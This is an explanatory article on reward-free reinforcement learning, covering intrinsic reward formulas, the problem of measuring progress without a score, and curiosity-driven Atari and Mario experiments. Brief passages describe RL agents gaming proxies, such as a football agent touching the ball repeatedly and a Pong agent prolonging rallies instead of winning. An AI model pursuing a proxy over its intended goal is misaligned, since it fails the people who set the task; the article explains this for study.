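# Reward-free reinforcement learning: training agents on intrinsic signals alone and measuring their progress

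## What does it mean to train an agent without an outside reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward. In most work the reward comes from outside the agent, for example from the points in a game or from a formula an engineer wrote to measure how well the agent does a task.

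Reward-free reinforcement learning removes the outside reward. The name is slightly misleading, because the agent usually still learns from a reward that it computes from its own experience, for example by measuring how badly it predicted the result of its last action. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way in 54 environments, and many of the agents learned to earn game points even though points were never used in their training. Most of the difficulty of the subject starts with the question of whether points are the right measure of such an agent's progress.

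### States, returns and the end of an episode

At any moment the environment is in some *state*, a full description of everything that affects what happens next. The agent usually gets only an *observation*, which can leave out much of the state. An agent in a maze, for example, sees only the corridor ahead of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that one image of a door can match many different places. The agent responds with an *action*, chosen by a rule called its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a finish, such as a single game.

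The agent's objective is the total reward over the future, with later rewards counting for less. This total is the *discounted return*:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1, given at the maze's exit. An agent that needs 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets about 0.84, so the shorter route has a slightly higher return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends.

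The *value function* gives the average return the agent can expect from a given state under its current policy. A return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step, so many learning methods can update their value estimates before the game ends. They add the reward just received to the discounted estimate of the next state's value, then move the old estimate towards that sum.

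The *end-of-episode signal* is a flag, often called "done", that marks the end of a game or trial, so the learner counts the value of everything afterwards as zero. Without the flag, the learner includes the value of whatever comes next, typically the opening screen of a new game. Burda and colleagues removed the flag from their experiments because it can leak information about the score, so in their set-up "death is just another transition to the agent".

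### What makes a reward intrinsic

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning places the "critic", which sends rewards to the agent, in the environment. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the "agent" in this diagram is only the component that learns from reward, not a whole animal or robot. A real animal's critic is part of its nervous system, so on this reading all rewards are internal in the anatomical sense. Barto accepted that a formal distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is "elusive".

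Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can still be distinguished by what goes into calculating them, regardless of where the calculation happens. An extrinsic reward, such as a game score, comes from the environment or its designer. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, without reference to a task. The learning algorithm can be identical in both cases.

Some rewards are intrinsic by the definition above but still depend on a fair amount of human judgment about what is worth learning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Singh, Barto and Chentanez put a simulated agent with an eye and a hand into a playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent received intrinsic reward when a change in light or sound was unexpected, in proportion to its prediction error. Nobody set it a task, but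 the designers had decided beforehand that changes in light and sound were the interesting events, and they had stocked the room with things that produce them.

### Four set-ups that are easy to confuse

Researchers use terms like "curiosity" and "intrinsic motivation" for experiments in which agents learn from quite different signals. In the table, rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and η is a weight that the experimenter chooses.

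| Set-up | Learning signal | Reward-free? |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward only | rᵉ | No |
| Extrinsic reward plus an exploration bonus | rᵉ + η rⁱ | No |
| Intrinsic reward only | rⁱ | Yes |
| Intrinsic reward first, downstream task later | rⁱ, then rᵉ once someone reveals the task | In the first phase |

Training counts as reward-free when no extrinsic reward enters the learning signal, however small its weight would have been.

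Learning from extrinsic reward alone works well when rewards are frequent but poorly when nearly every state gives a reward of zero, because the agent then has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. The common remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which may lead the agent to the extrinsic reward.

Adding a bonus changes the problem that the agent is solving. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a lasting bonus can pull the policy away from the best solution of the original task, and recommends bonuses that fade as the agent learns about its environment. How to shift the weighting during training is still an open question, and *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to look for good schedules. The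 term "intrinsic reward" is also ambiguous, since *Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 overview, applies it both to a bonus on top of the regular reward and to methods that need no external reward.

With intrinsic reward alone, the score plays no part in learning. In a game where points are rare, this can be hard to distinguish from the bonus set-up, because rᵉ is zero until the first point arrives and both agents learn from the same kind of signal. After that, the agent with the bonus set-up has a reason to go back for more points, while the purely intrinsic agent goes back only if something there still earns it intrinsic reward. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) trained two well-known exploration agents both ways in three Atari games, once on intrinsic reward only and once on both rewards together. To tell whether an experiment was reward-free, one therefore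 has to check which rewards the agent was trained on, not just the name of the method.

In the remaining set-up, the agent explores to prepare for a task it will be given later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines this strictly. The agent first explores the environment for a fixed number of episodes without collecting rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly one an adversary chose to be difficult, and must work out a nearly optimal policy for it from the data it has already gathered. The agent must explore without knowing the task, but the definition doesn't require it to use curiosity or any other intrinsic signal.

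In a second playroom experiment, Singh and colleagues gave an extrinsic reward for making the toy monkey cry out, which takes fourteen steps in sequence, including turning on the light to find the music block, switching the light off again and kicking the ball into the bell. Averaged over 100 repetitions, an agent that also had intrinsic reward learned this far faster than one without. Both agents could earn the extrinsic reward from the beginning, so the experiment tests the effect of adding an exploration bonus to extrinsic reward. It is easily mistaken for a test of letting an agent play first and giving it the task later.

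### Why remove the reward

The practical motive is that good rewards are hard to write. A dense reward, one that gives frequent feedback, makes learning easier, but somebody has to design it for each environment, and mistakes are common. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of playing to win. More tasks mean more rewards to design. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, observed that a robot that keeps learning throughout its life should eventually manage thousands of tasks. Under the usual approach, engineers would have to write a reward function for each task and a graded series of easier versions to practise on. They would often misjudge the difficulty, because what looks easy to a person may be hard for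 a robot to learn.

The other motive comes from children, who learn a great deal before anyone sets them a task. Oudeyer and colleagues noted that infants often pass over the toys adults choose for them in favour of magazines, keys or flowers, and that they play for the sake of playing. The skills they gain are later useful for problems nobody had foreseen. This is a reason to try the approach, but it is not evidence that any particular formula captures what drives a child.

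The two motives also lead to different standards of success. Someone who wants to avoid the work of writing rewards will judge an agent by whether it still does the task, while someone who has child development in mind will judge it by how much it can do, including things that no task calls for.

### From Schmidhuber to deep learning

Barto traces the idea of a program that seeks out what is interesting to Lenat's AM system of 1976, but the reinforcement learning version began around 1990. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment reacts. His earlier design rewarded the agent for prediction errors, but he saw that such an agent would get stuck on anything random, so the new one rewarded improvement in the predictions. He added this reward to the external one "if there is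 any", which allows training on curiosity alone. Singh and colleagues connected intrinsic reward to reusable skills in 2004, so that an agent that had learned to switch on the light could use that skill as a single step in a longer task. Oudeyer and colleagues used learning progress to reward a physical robot on a baby's play mat, and the robot moved from easy activities to harder ones and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. Deep learning later allowed agents to work directly from screen images, and by 2018 Burda and colleagues could train agents on curiosity alone in 48 Atari games and several other environments, with few changes between them.

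### Where the experiments take place

A few environments come up repeatedly. The Atari games are emulated console games in which the agent sees the screen and chooses joystick moves. In Breakout, it bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, is notoriously hard because even the first points require a long chain of correct jumps and climbs. Super Mario Bros. is Nintendo's side-scrolling platform game, in which the player generally progresses by moving right. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with a new map in every episode and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Craftax rebuilds Crafter to run many times faster on graphics processors and adds a larger, harder version. The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies, including walkers and robot arms, which the agent moves by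 setting forces at the joints.

### The measurement problem

An engineer who trains an agent on its score can track progress by watching the score rise, but if the score isn't used in training, it isn't obvious what to track.

The early experimenters could get round this problem because they had built their own worlds and knew what there was to learn. Schmidhuber's agent moved among 100 states in a world whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable, and he judged its world model only on the predictable ones. The model's error on these fell up to ten times faster than under random search. Oudeyer and colleagues simulated a robot that made sounds at a toy. Sounds in one range made the toy jump to the robot, which was trivial to predict. Sounds in a second range made it wander at random. Sounds in a third range left the toy still, and its distance from the robot depended on how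 the robot moved, which was learnable but took effort. They tested the robot's predictions only in this third range, and found that it reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than a robot acting at random. These measures are sensible, but they require knowing in advance what can be learned, and nobody knows that for Montezuma's Revenge or Minecraft.

One option is to use the score only after training, to evaluate the agent. Burda and colleagues did this but acknowledged that the score is "just a proxy for pure exploration", since a game's points may have nothing to do with how a curious agent explores. Matusch and colleagues similarly objected that most environments come with a single predefined task, although one can imagine many others. An agent that had visited every room of a game without picking up a point would get the same score as one that had stood still. The score can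 also influence the research without entering the learning signal, if experimenters keep checking it while choosing between methods.

Researchers can instead measure something other than task performance, but they have to justify the choice. In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues argued for this approach because they thought predefined tasks were a poor test of development that is supposed to be independent of tasks. They also warned of an "anthropomorphic bias" towards whatever humans happen to learn. They suggested tracking quantities inside the robot, such as its accumulated learning progress, applying mathematical measures of complexity to its behaviour from outside, or having an observer divide its development into stages as a child psychologist would.

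All of these rest on assumptions. Internal quantities are misleading if the agent can raise them without learning anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a novelty bonus that, over a long enough run, gives more reward for keeping a random display switched on than for inspecting the world. An outside measure requires a rule for when two situations count as different, and a person has to draw the boundaries between stages. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that complexity "is always related to a given observer".

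## How does an agent generate its own reward?

In most designs, a second learned model calculates the intrinsic reward and trains alongside the policy. After each action, the agent stores a *transition*: the observation before, the action, and the observation after. The second model turns the transition into a number, which becomes the policy's reward. The second model then trains on the same transition, so a similar one usually earns less next time. For example, the intrinsic reward for picking up a key in a game tends to shrink as the agent does it repeatedly, even though the game still awards 100 points each time.

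Methods differ mainly in what the reward measures. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) sorts 24 intrinsic rewards into three families. *Curiosity* rewards depend on how well a model predicts, *entropy* rewards on how little experience the agent has of situations like its current one, and *competency* rewards on how much the agent's choices affect what happens. The boundaries are loose, and several methods combine families.

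### Prediction error

Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong. Computing it takes two networks. A feature network, written φ, turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and a forward model, f, predicts from the current observation and action what that list will be one step later. The reward is the squared error:

rⁱₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The agent calculates the reward by subtracting the predicted features from the observed ones, squaring the differences and adding them up. For example, if there are two features, and the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) but the next observation has features (0.6, 0.2), the predictions are off by 0.4 and 0.3, so the reward is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. Training then moves the prediction towards what happened. If the model predicts (0.5, 0.3) when the agent repeats the action, and the outcome is the same, the reward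 drops to 0.02.

In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues started from a more general quantity, *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model's probability distribution is a bell curve of fixed width centered on its prediction, surprisal equals the squared error, apart from a scale factor and a constant.

The size of this reward depends on the scale of the features as well as on what the agent has learned. Doubling every feature value would raise the 0.25 in the example to 1 without changing what the agent has learned. Burda and colleagues therefore divided the rewards by a running estimate of how much the discounted return varies. This keeps learning steady, but it also means the absolute level of the reward carries little information.

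### Four feature spaces

The choice of φ determines which prediction errors count toward the reward. Burda and colleagues compared four options, looking for features that were *compact* (few numbers, no irrelevant detail), *sufficient* (nothing important lost) and *stable* (the same observation keeps the same features throughout training).

The simplest method is to skip the feature network and predict the pixels of the next screen. Pixels keep all the information on the screen, and the representation stays fixed during training. But pixels are hard to predict, and small irrelevant details can dominate the prediction error.

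Fixed random features come from an image-processing network whose weights the experimenter sets at random and never trains. The features for a given image therefore never change, and the experimenter can use as few of them as they like. However, a random network may happen to discard something important.

Autoencoder features come from a network that learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Burda and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which represents each image by a probability distribution, and took the mean of that distribution as the features. To reconstruct the image well, the features must keep most of what is on the screen, including noise.

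Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations. The network only has to retain information that helps identify the action, so its features tend to describe things under the agent's immediate control, such as its own position. They may omit important things that the agent can't immediately affect, such as an approaching enemy.

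| Feature space | Compact? | Sufficient? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

Stability matters because when the features change during training, the reward for an event changes too, even if the game and the agent's knowledge of it stay the same. Training the features in advance would avoid this, but it would require images from all over the game, and an agent that hasn't explored yet only has images from near the start. No option clearly meets every criterion, so the choice depends on experiment. In the games, pixels did badly and random features did surprisingly well.

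### Random network distillation

A prediction-error reward doesn't have to involve predicting the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent an arbitrary puzzle about the present. A *target* network g, with random weights that never change, turns the current observation into a list of numbers. A *predictor* network ĝ trains on the observations the agent has met, and learns to produce the same list. The reward is the remaining error:

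rⁱ = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, but the error in predicting it is useful. Neural networks do better on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar observation. If g gives (0.6, 0.2) for some screen and ĝ gives (0.2, 0.5), the reward is 0.25 again, but this time it measures how new the screen is rather than whether the agent could foresee it.

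Burda and colleagues distinguished four causes of prediction error: too little similar training data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model that is too weak or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. An exploration reward should respond only to the lack of data. Their design removes randomness and model weakness because the target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the experimenter can make the predictor large enough to copy the target.

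A predictor that copied the target perfectly would have no error even on screens the agent had never seen, so the reward would vanish. Burda and colleagues checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many images of zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then tested it on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictor did not generalise to everything.

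The reward is easy to compute, but the target network can't adapt to its inputs, so Burda and colleagues had to rescale the observations to a standard range. Otherwise, the target's output might barely vary. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on a suitable random initialisation and that the reward fades once the predictor has adapted well enough. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) samples the target's output from a normal distribution, aiming to make the reward more consistent.

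### Counting visits

Novelty can also be measured by counting. If an agent has visited a state N times, the usual count bonus is

rⁱ = 1/√N

A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, gives 0.5 after 4 visits and 0.1 after 100. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. A bonus of 1/N would fall much faster, to 0.01 after 100 visits. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that a bonus which never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/N can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour on a task, because the agent explores too little.

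Counting state visits requires no learned model when the states are few and easy to tell apart. It fails on game screens because almost every image differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so nearly every count is zero.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. The agent trains a density model, which gives each image a probability according to how well it fits what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of the current image, and let ρ′ be its probability after the model has trained on that image once more. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ visits to this image out of n̂ in total, then

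ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

An image that has appeared 4 times in 100 has ρ = 0.04, and one more sighting raises this to 5/101, or about 0.0495. The formula then gives a pseudo-count of 4, which matches the actual count. If the probability had risen only from 0.04 to 0.0401, the pseudo-count would be about 384, because the model had little left to learn from the image, and the bonus would be about 0.05.

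Unlike a real count, a pseudo-count can be well above zero for an image the agent has never seen, as long as it has seen similar ones. Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the true number of visits, but it remained only a fraction of that number. The ratio between the pseudo-counts for the top and the starting position also differed from the ratio of the real counts. Pseudo-counts are good for ranking situations by familiarity, but not for estimating how often the agent has encountered them.

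### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Another way to reward coverage is to aim for high entropy, meaning that the agent's observations are spread widely and evenly. Estimating the entropy of screen images directly would again need a density model. In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) got round this by looking at distances between observations: where experience is thin, the nearest neighbours are far away. Their method, APT (Active Pre-Training), takes the features z of the observation that the agent has just reached, finds the k closest points in a random sample of stored experience, and computes

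rⁱ = log(1 + average of ‖z − zⱼ‖ⁿ over the k neighbours)

where n is the number of features and the 1 keeps the logarithm well-behaved. Take the same two points as before, so the agent has reached (0.6, 0.2), and let its single nearest neighbour be (0.2, 0.5). The distance is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the reward is log 1.25, or about 0.22. No forward model is involved, so a place can earn a high reward even if the agent predicted it perfectly, provided that it lies far from everything in the sample.

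Distances between raw images mean very little, so the agent also has to learn features in which distances are meaningful. Liu and Abbeel used *contrastive learning* for this. They made two copies of each image, altered by small random shifts and colour changes, and trained the features to place the two copies closer to each other than to copies of other images. The method therefore relies on a reasonable human judgement that small shifts and colour changes don't matter.

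Rewards described as APT may use different features in different studies. For example, Keller and colleagues tested an "APT-style" reward whose features were trained to push neighbours further apart, without contrastive learning.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

With count bonuses and random network distillation, the agent has no reason to return to a place once it has become familiar, even if something unexplored lies just beyond it. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by multiplying two kinds of novelty.

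Episodic novelty compares the current observation only with what the agent has seen in the same episode. The agent stores the features of every observation in a memory that it empties at the start of each episode. It then makes a soft count over the nearest stored entries, where an identical entry counts as one visit and an entry at a typical distance counts as about a thousandth of a visit. The episodic reward is roughly one over the square root of this count. A room that the agent has entered in a thousand earlier episodes is therefore as rewarding as one it has never entered, if both are equally different from what it has seen in the current episode.

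Lifelong novelty comes from random network distillation. A factor α compares the current prediction error with its running mean μ and standard deviation σ:

α = 1 + (error − μ)/σ

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues calculate the full reward by multiplying the episodic reward by α, which they keep between 1 and 5. Suppose the soft count is 4, which gives an episodic reward of 0.5. If the prediction error is two standard deviations above its mean, α is 3 and the agent receives 1.5. If the error is at or below the mean, α is 1 and the agent still receives 0.5. A state that has become familiar over the agent's lifetime therefore loses only the extra reward, and the agent still has a reason to return to it.

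The episodic memory uses inverse-dynamics features, which keep only information that helps to identify the agent's own actions. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the example of an agent standing still in a busy city. With ordinary features, it could collect reward without doing anything, because the pedestrians and cars would constantly form new arrangements. Inverse-dynamics features should leave the traffic out. The group added this reward to the game score as an exploration bonus, but it can be calculated without the score, and Keller and colleagues later trained an exploring policy on it alone.

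### Information gain and disagreement

Information gain is meant to measure how much an agent learns from an observation, which may be little even if the observation is unfamiliar. The agent has a set of candidate models of the environment, each with a probability of being right. A new observation changes these probabilities, and the information gain is the size of the change (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities).

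For large models this is usually too expensive to compute. Bellemare and colleagues did, however, connect it to counting. For a mixture of density models in which seeing an image never makes it less probable, they proved that

information gain ≤ log ρ′ − log ρ ≤ 1/N̂

The image with a pseudo-count of 4 can therefore yield an information gain of at most 0.25. This bound applies to learning which observations are common, not to learning what actions do.

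For the effects of actions, the standard shortcut is to train several forward models and see whether they agree. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, used five, each with different starting weights and a different random selection of the agent's experience. Where the agent has plenty of data, all five learn the same answer. Elsewhere their predictions differ, and the reward is the variance of the predictions:

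rⁱ = average over the models of ‖fₖ(xₜ, aₜ) − f̄(xₜ, aₜ)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. With only two models, predicting (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.2), the average is (0.4, 0.35). Each prediction is at a squared distance of 0.0625 from it, so that is the reward.

This formula doesn't use the actual next observation, so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it. It can also calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward, and use that to improve its policy directly. The method suits agents with a world model, because the reward is available for imagined steps as well as real ones. *InDRiVE* (2025), for example, trains a simulated driving agent on disagreement about the next compressed state of its world model. Where outcomes are random, all the models should eventually predict the same average, so the reward fades, whereas a reward based on prediction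 error would not.

It matters that the variance is taken over predictions rather than errors. Suppose that two models predict (0.2, 0.5) and (1.0, −0.1), and the truth is (0.6, 0.2). Both have a squared error of exactly 0.25, so the variance of their errors is zero even though their predictions differ. Pathak and colleagues tried rewarding the variance of the errors, and it worked much worse. However, disagreement gives no reward when all the models make the same mistake. It is a practical substitute for information gain rather than a direct measurement of it.

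### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no wine to open, because it is good to have options. Empowerment turns this into a number. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions could carry into what it observes next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over all ways of choosing the action

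The *mutual information* I is the uncertainty about the next observation S′ before one knows the action A, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the agent has two actions, and each always leads to a different outcome. If the agent picks between them by tossing a coin, an onlooker has one bit of uncertainty about the outcome before learning the action and none afterwards, so empowerment is one bit. If both actions lead to the same outcome, empowerment is zero. If each action works only nine times in ten and otherwise produces the other action's outcome, empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

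The empowerment calculation usually looks several steps ahead and treats a whole sequence of actions as one choice. In an environment without randomness, the result is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can end up in. A maze junction from which it can end up in eight different places scores three bits, and a dead end with two possible end points scores one. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes an agent that maximises empowerment as heading for the state from which it can reach the most future states.

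The maximum makes this a measure of potential influence. The coin toss in the example only scores the state, and the agent doesn't have to act that way, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states explicitly. Empowerment can be *open-loop*, where the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, or *closed-loop*, where each action can respond to what has happened so far.

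Calculating empowerment requires a model of what every action would do and a separate maximisation for every state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as needing too much computation to run on a robot as it acts, so practical methods approximate it. When movements are continuous, an agent that could sense its position with unlimited precision could encode unlimited information in tiny differences, and its empowerment would be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the observations to prevent this, and has the designer choose which parts of the state count. The resulting number of bits depends on both the noise and the designer's choice.

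Empowerment differs from exploration rewards because Salge and colleagues intended it to complement curiosity, not to drive exploration. An agent in a highly empowered state may have no incentive to leave, even if it has seen little of the rest of the world.

### Skill discovery

Skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole patterns of behaviour. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced a method, DIAYN for short, in which the agent learns a set of skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach. At the start of each episode the program picks a skill number z at random, and the policy receives z as an extra input until the episode ends. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at each state and outputs a probability for every skill. The reward is

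rⁱ = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the discriminator's probability for the correct skill and p is the probability of having picked that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, p is 0.25. If the discriminator can't tell the skills apart, q is also 0.25 and the reward is zero. If it identifies the skill with certainty, the reward is log 4, which is two bits. If it gives the correct skill only 5%, the reward is negative. Training improves the discriminator and the policy together, so the skills drift towards different parts of the environment.

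The discriminator receives states but not actions, because actions that don't visibly change the environment shouldn't count as different skills. For example, a robot hand can squeeze a cup harder without any visible effect. Eysenbach and colleagues also reward each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which makes the skills more distinct. They sample all skills with equal probability throughout training. An earlier method learned these probabilities and soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the skills that were already distinct got most of the practice.

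Eysenbach and colleagues point out that their method, DIAYN, can be seen as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose "actions" are entire skills. But the discriminator needs only a small difference between states to tell two skills apart, and once it can do this with certainty, the agent has no further incentive to go anywhere new. Liu and Abbeel criticised DIAYN and similar methods for this reason, saying they contain no explicit exploration.

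### Temporal contrast

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on which states tend to follow which. Its method, C-TeC, trains two encoders. One, φ, turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other, ψ, does the same for a later state.

For each training example, the program takes a state and action from a stored episode and picks a later state s_f from the same episode. The gap between them is random, and each extra step multiplies its probability by γ. A γ of 0.99 gives an average gap of about 100 steps, while the 0.3 that Mohamed and colleagues used in Craftax rarely gives a gap longer than two. Training is contrastive, as in APT, but the matching pair is two moments in one episode instead of two copies of one image. The encoders learn to place the state and action closer to s_f than to the later states from other examples.

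The reward is the distance that remains:

rⁱ = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

It is high when the encoders fail to connect an action with what followed it. To explain what this encourages, Mohamed and colleagues consider perfect encoders, for which closeness measures how much more likely s_f is after this state and action than in the agent's stored experience as a whole. The expected reward then splits into two terms:

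expected reward = H(S_f | s, a) + average of log p(s_f)

The entropy H is the *surprise* term, and it is high when many different futures could follow. The other is the *familiarity* term, and it is high when those futures are common in the agent's memory. (The equation can hold only up to a constant, because a distance is never negative and the right-hand side is never positive.)

The two terms favor different actions, as a small example shows. Suppose half of the later states in memory are A, a quarter are B, an eighth are C and an eighth are D. Four possible actions would then have the following scores, in bits.

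| What follows the action | Surprise | Familiarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, for certain | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| A, for certain | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A or B, equally likely | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| A, B, C or D, in the same proportions as in memory | 1.75 | −1.75 | 0 |

A count bonus would be highest for reaching C or D, the rarest states. The idealised C-TeC reward is lowest for an action that is certain to lead to one particular state of those two, and highest for an action after which any state in the agent's past experience could follow, with the same probability as its frequency in that experience.

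The familiarity term can even outweigh the other term. Mohamed and colleagues describe a small tree with two branches. On the left branch, the agent moves down one level at every step and soon reaches the end. On the right branch, it stays where it is 90% of the time. The agent that maximises the C-TeC reward goes left, where the future is completely predictable, because the end of that branch dominates its memory and the future there matches the memory best. Their description of the method as seeking states with unpredictable futures therefore covers only one of the two terms.

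It is therefore less obvious why C-TeC makes an agent explore than why a count bonus does. One reason is that the memory keeps changing, since every new state the agent meets becomes part of what counts as familiar. Another is that the encoders are imperfect, and the reward is higher wherever they haven't yet learned what an action leads to, which makes C-TeC partly a form of prediction-error curiosity. This second effect seems to be essential, because the agent explored poorly when Mohamed and colleagues replaced the two encoders with a single network that scores state, action and future together.

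The policy learns from the distance alone. The encoders' training loss also contains a second quantity, which compares the state and action with all the other later states in the batch, but the reward deliberately omits it. That quantity roughly tracks how often the agent has visited its current state, so adding it to the reward would encourage the agent to stay in places it already knows well.

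## What do agents learn in games from curiosity alone?

In 2018, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction-error curiosity alone. In most Atari games, these agents scored more points than an agent that pressed buttons at random. The study remains the usual reference for the subject because it applied one method to dozens of environments, including some where the method failed.

### The experiment

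The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent controlled both paddles, two simulated robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. One of the mazes had a television that showed random channels. In the Atari games and Mario, the agent saw the last four screens, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and each action lasted four frames.

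Burda and colleagues chose PPO (proximal policy optimisation) as the learning algorithm because it needs little tuning. PPO changes the policy in small, limited steps. They usually ran 128 copies of an environment at once and pooled the experience, which made learning much more stable, but they could run only 32 for the robots and mazes. Most results average three training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

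In the games and robot tasks, the agents learned from the curiosity reward alone. They received no end-of-episode signal, and the researchers used the score only to evaluate them. The published maze results, however, come from agents that were also rewarded for reaching a goal, so those results belong with the exploration bonuses.

### What the agents learned

The group first compared all four feature spaces on eight Atari games and Mario. Curiosity about raw pixels did badly in every game, and autoencoder features did well but were somewhat unstable, so the group tested only random features and inverse-dynamics features on the full set of 48 Atari games. The agent scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games.

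In Breakout, an agent can score points even when its only reward comes from its forward model's prediction errors. Each time the ball removes a brick, the remaining bricks form a pattern the agent has seen less often, so the errors grow. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which is familiar by then and yields almost no reward. Curiosity therefore favors keeping the ball in play and hitting more bricks, which also raises the score.

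In Pong, the curiosity reward only partly tracks the score. As training went on, games became longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of bounces. Winning a point ends the rally, so the agent had no particular incentive to win. In the two-player version, one agent controlled both paddles through a shared network. Every point won by one paddle was lost by the other, so Burda and colleagues measured the length of the games instead of the score. The rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator reached a limit and began cycling through random background colours, and the policy then stopped working.

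The most impressive result came in Mario, where an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128 discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The larger run did much better after the same number of network updates, but each update used far more experience, so the comparison does not show that the agent learned more from each frame. Burda and colleagues take the result as a sign that purely curious agents will improve as the underlying learning algorithms do.

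The robot tasks are harder to judge. In a juggling task with one paddle and two balls, the agent learned to intercept and strike the balls, and the number of bounces rose. The other robot was an "ant" with eight controllable joints on a racetrack. Its usual reward measures progress along the track, but a curious ant can walk in any direction, so that reward is a poor measure of how much it has explored. The evidence that it learned something like walking is a video, which Burda and colleagues released along with recordings for the rest of their 54 environments. The result may also depend on the method. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* (2022) reports that neither random network distillation nor disagreement produced any interesting behaviour in an ant robot.

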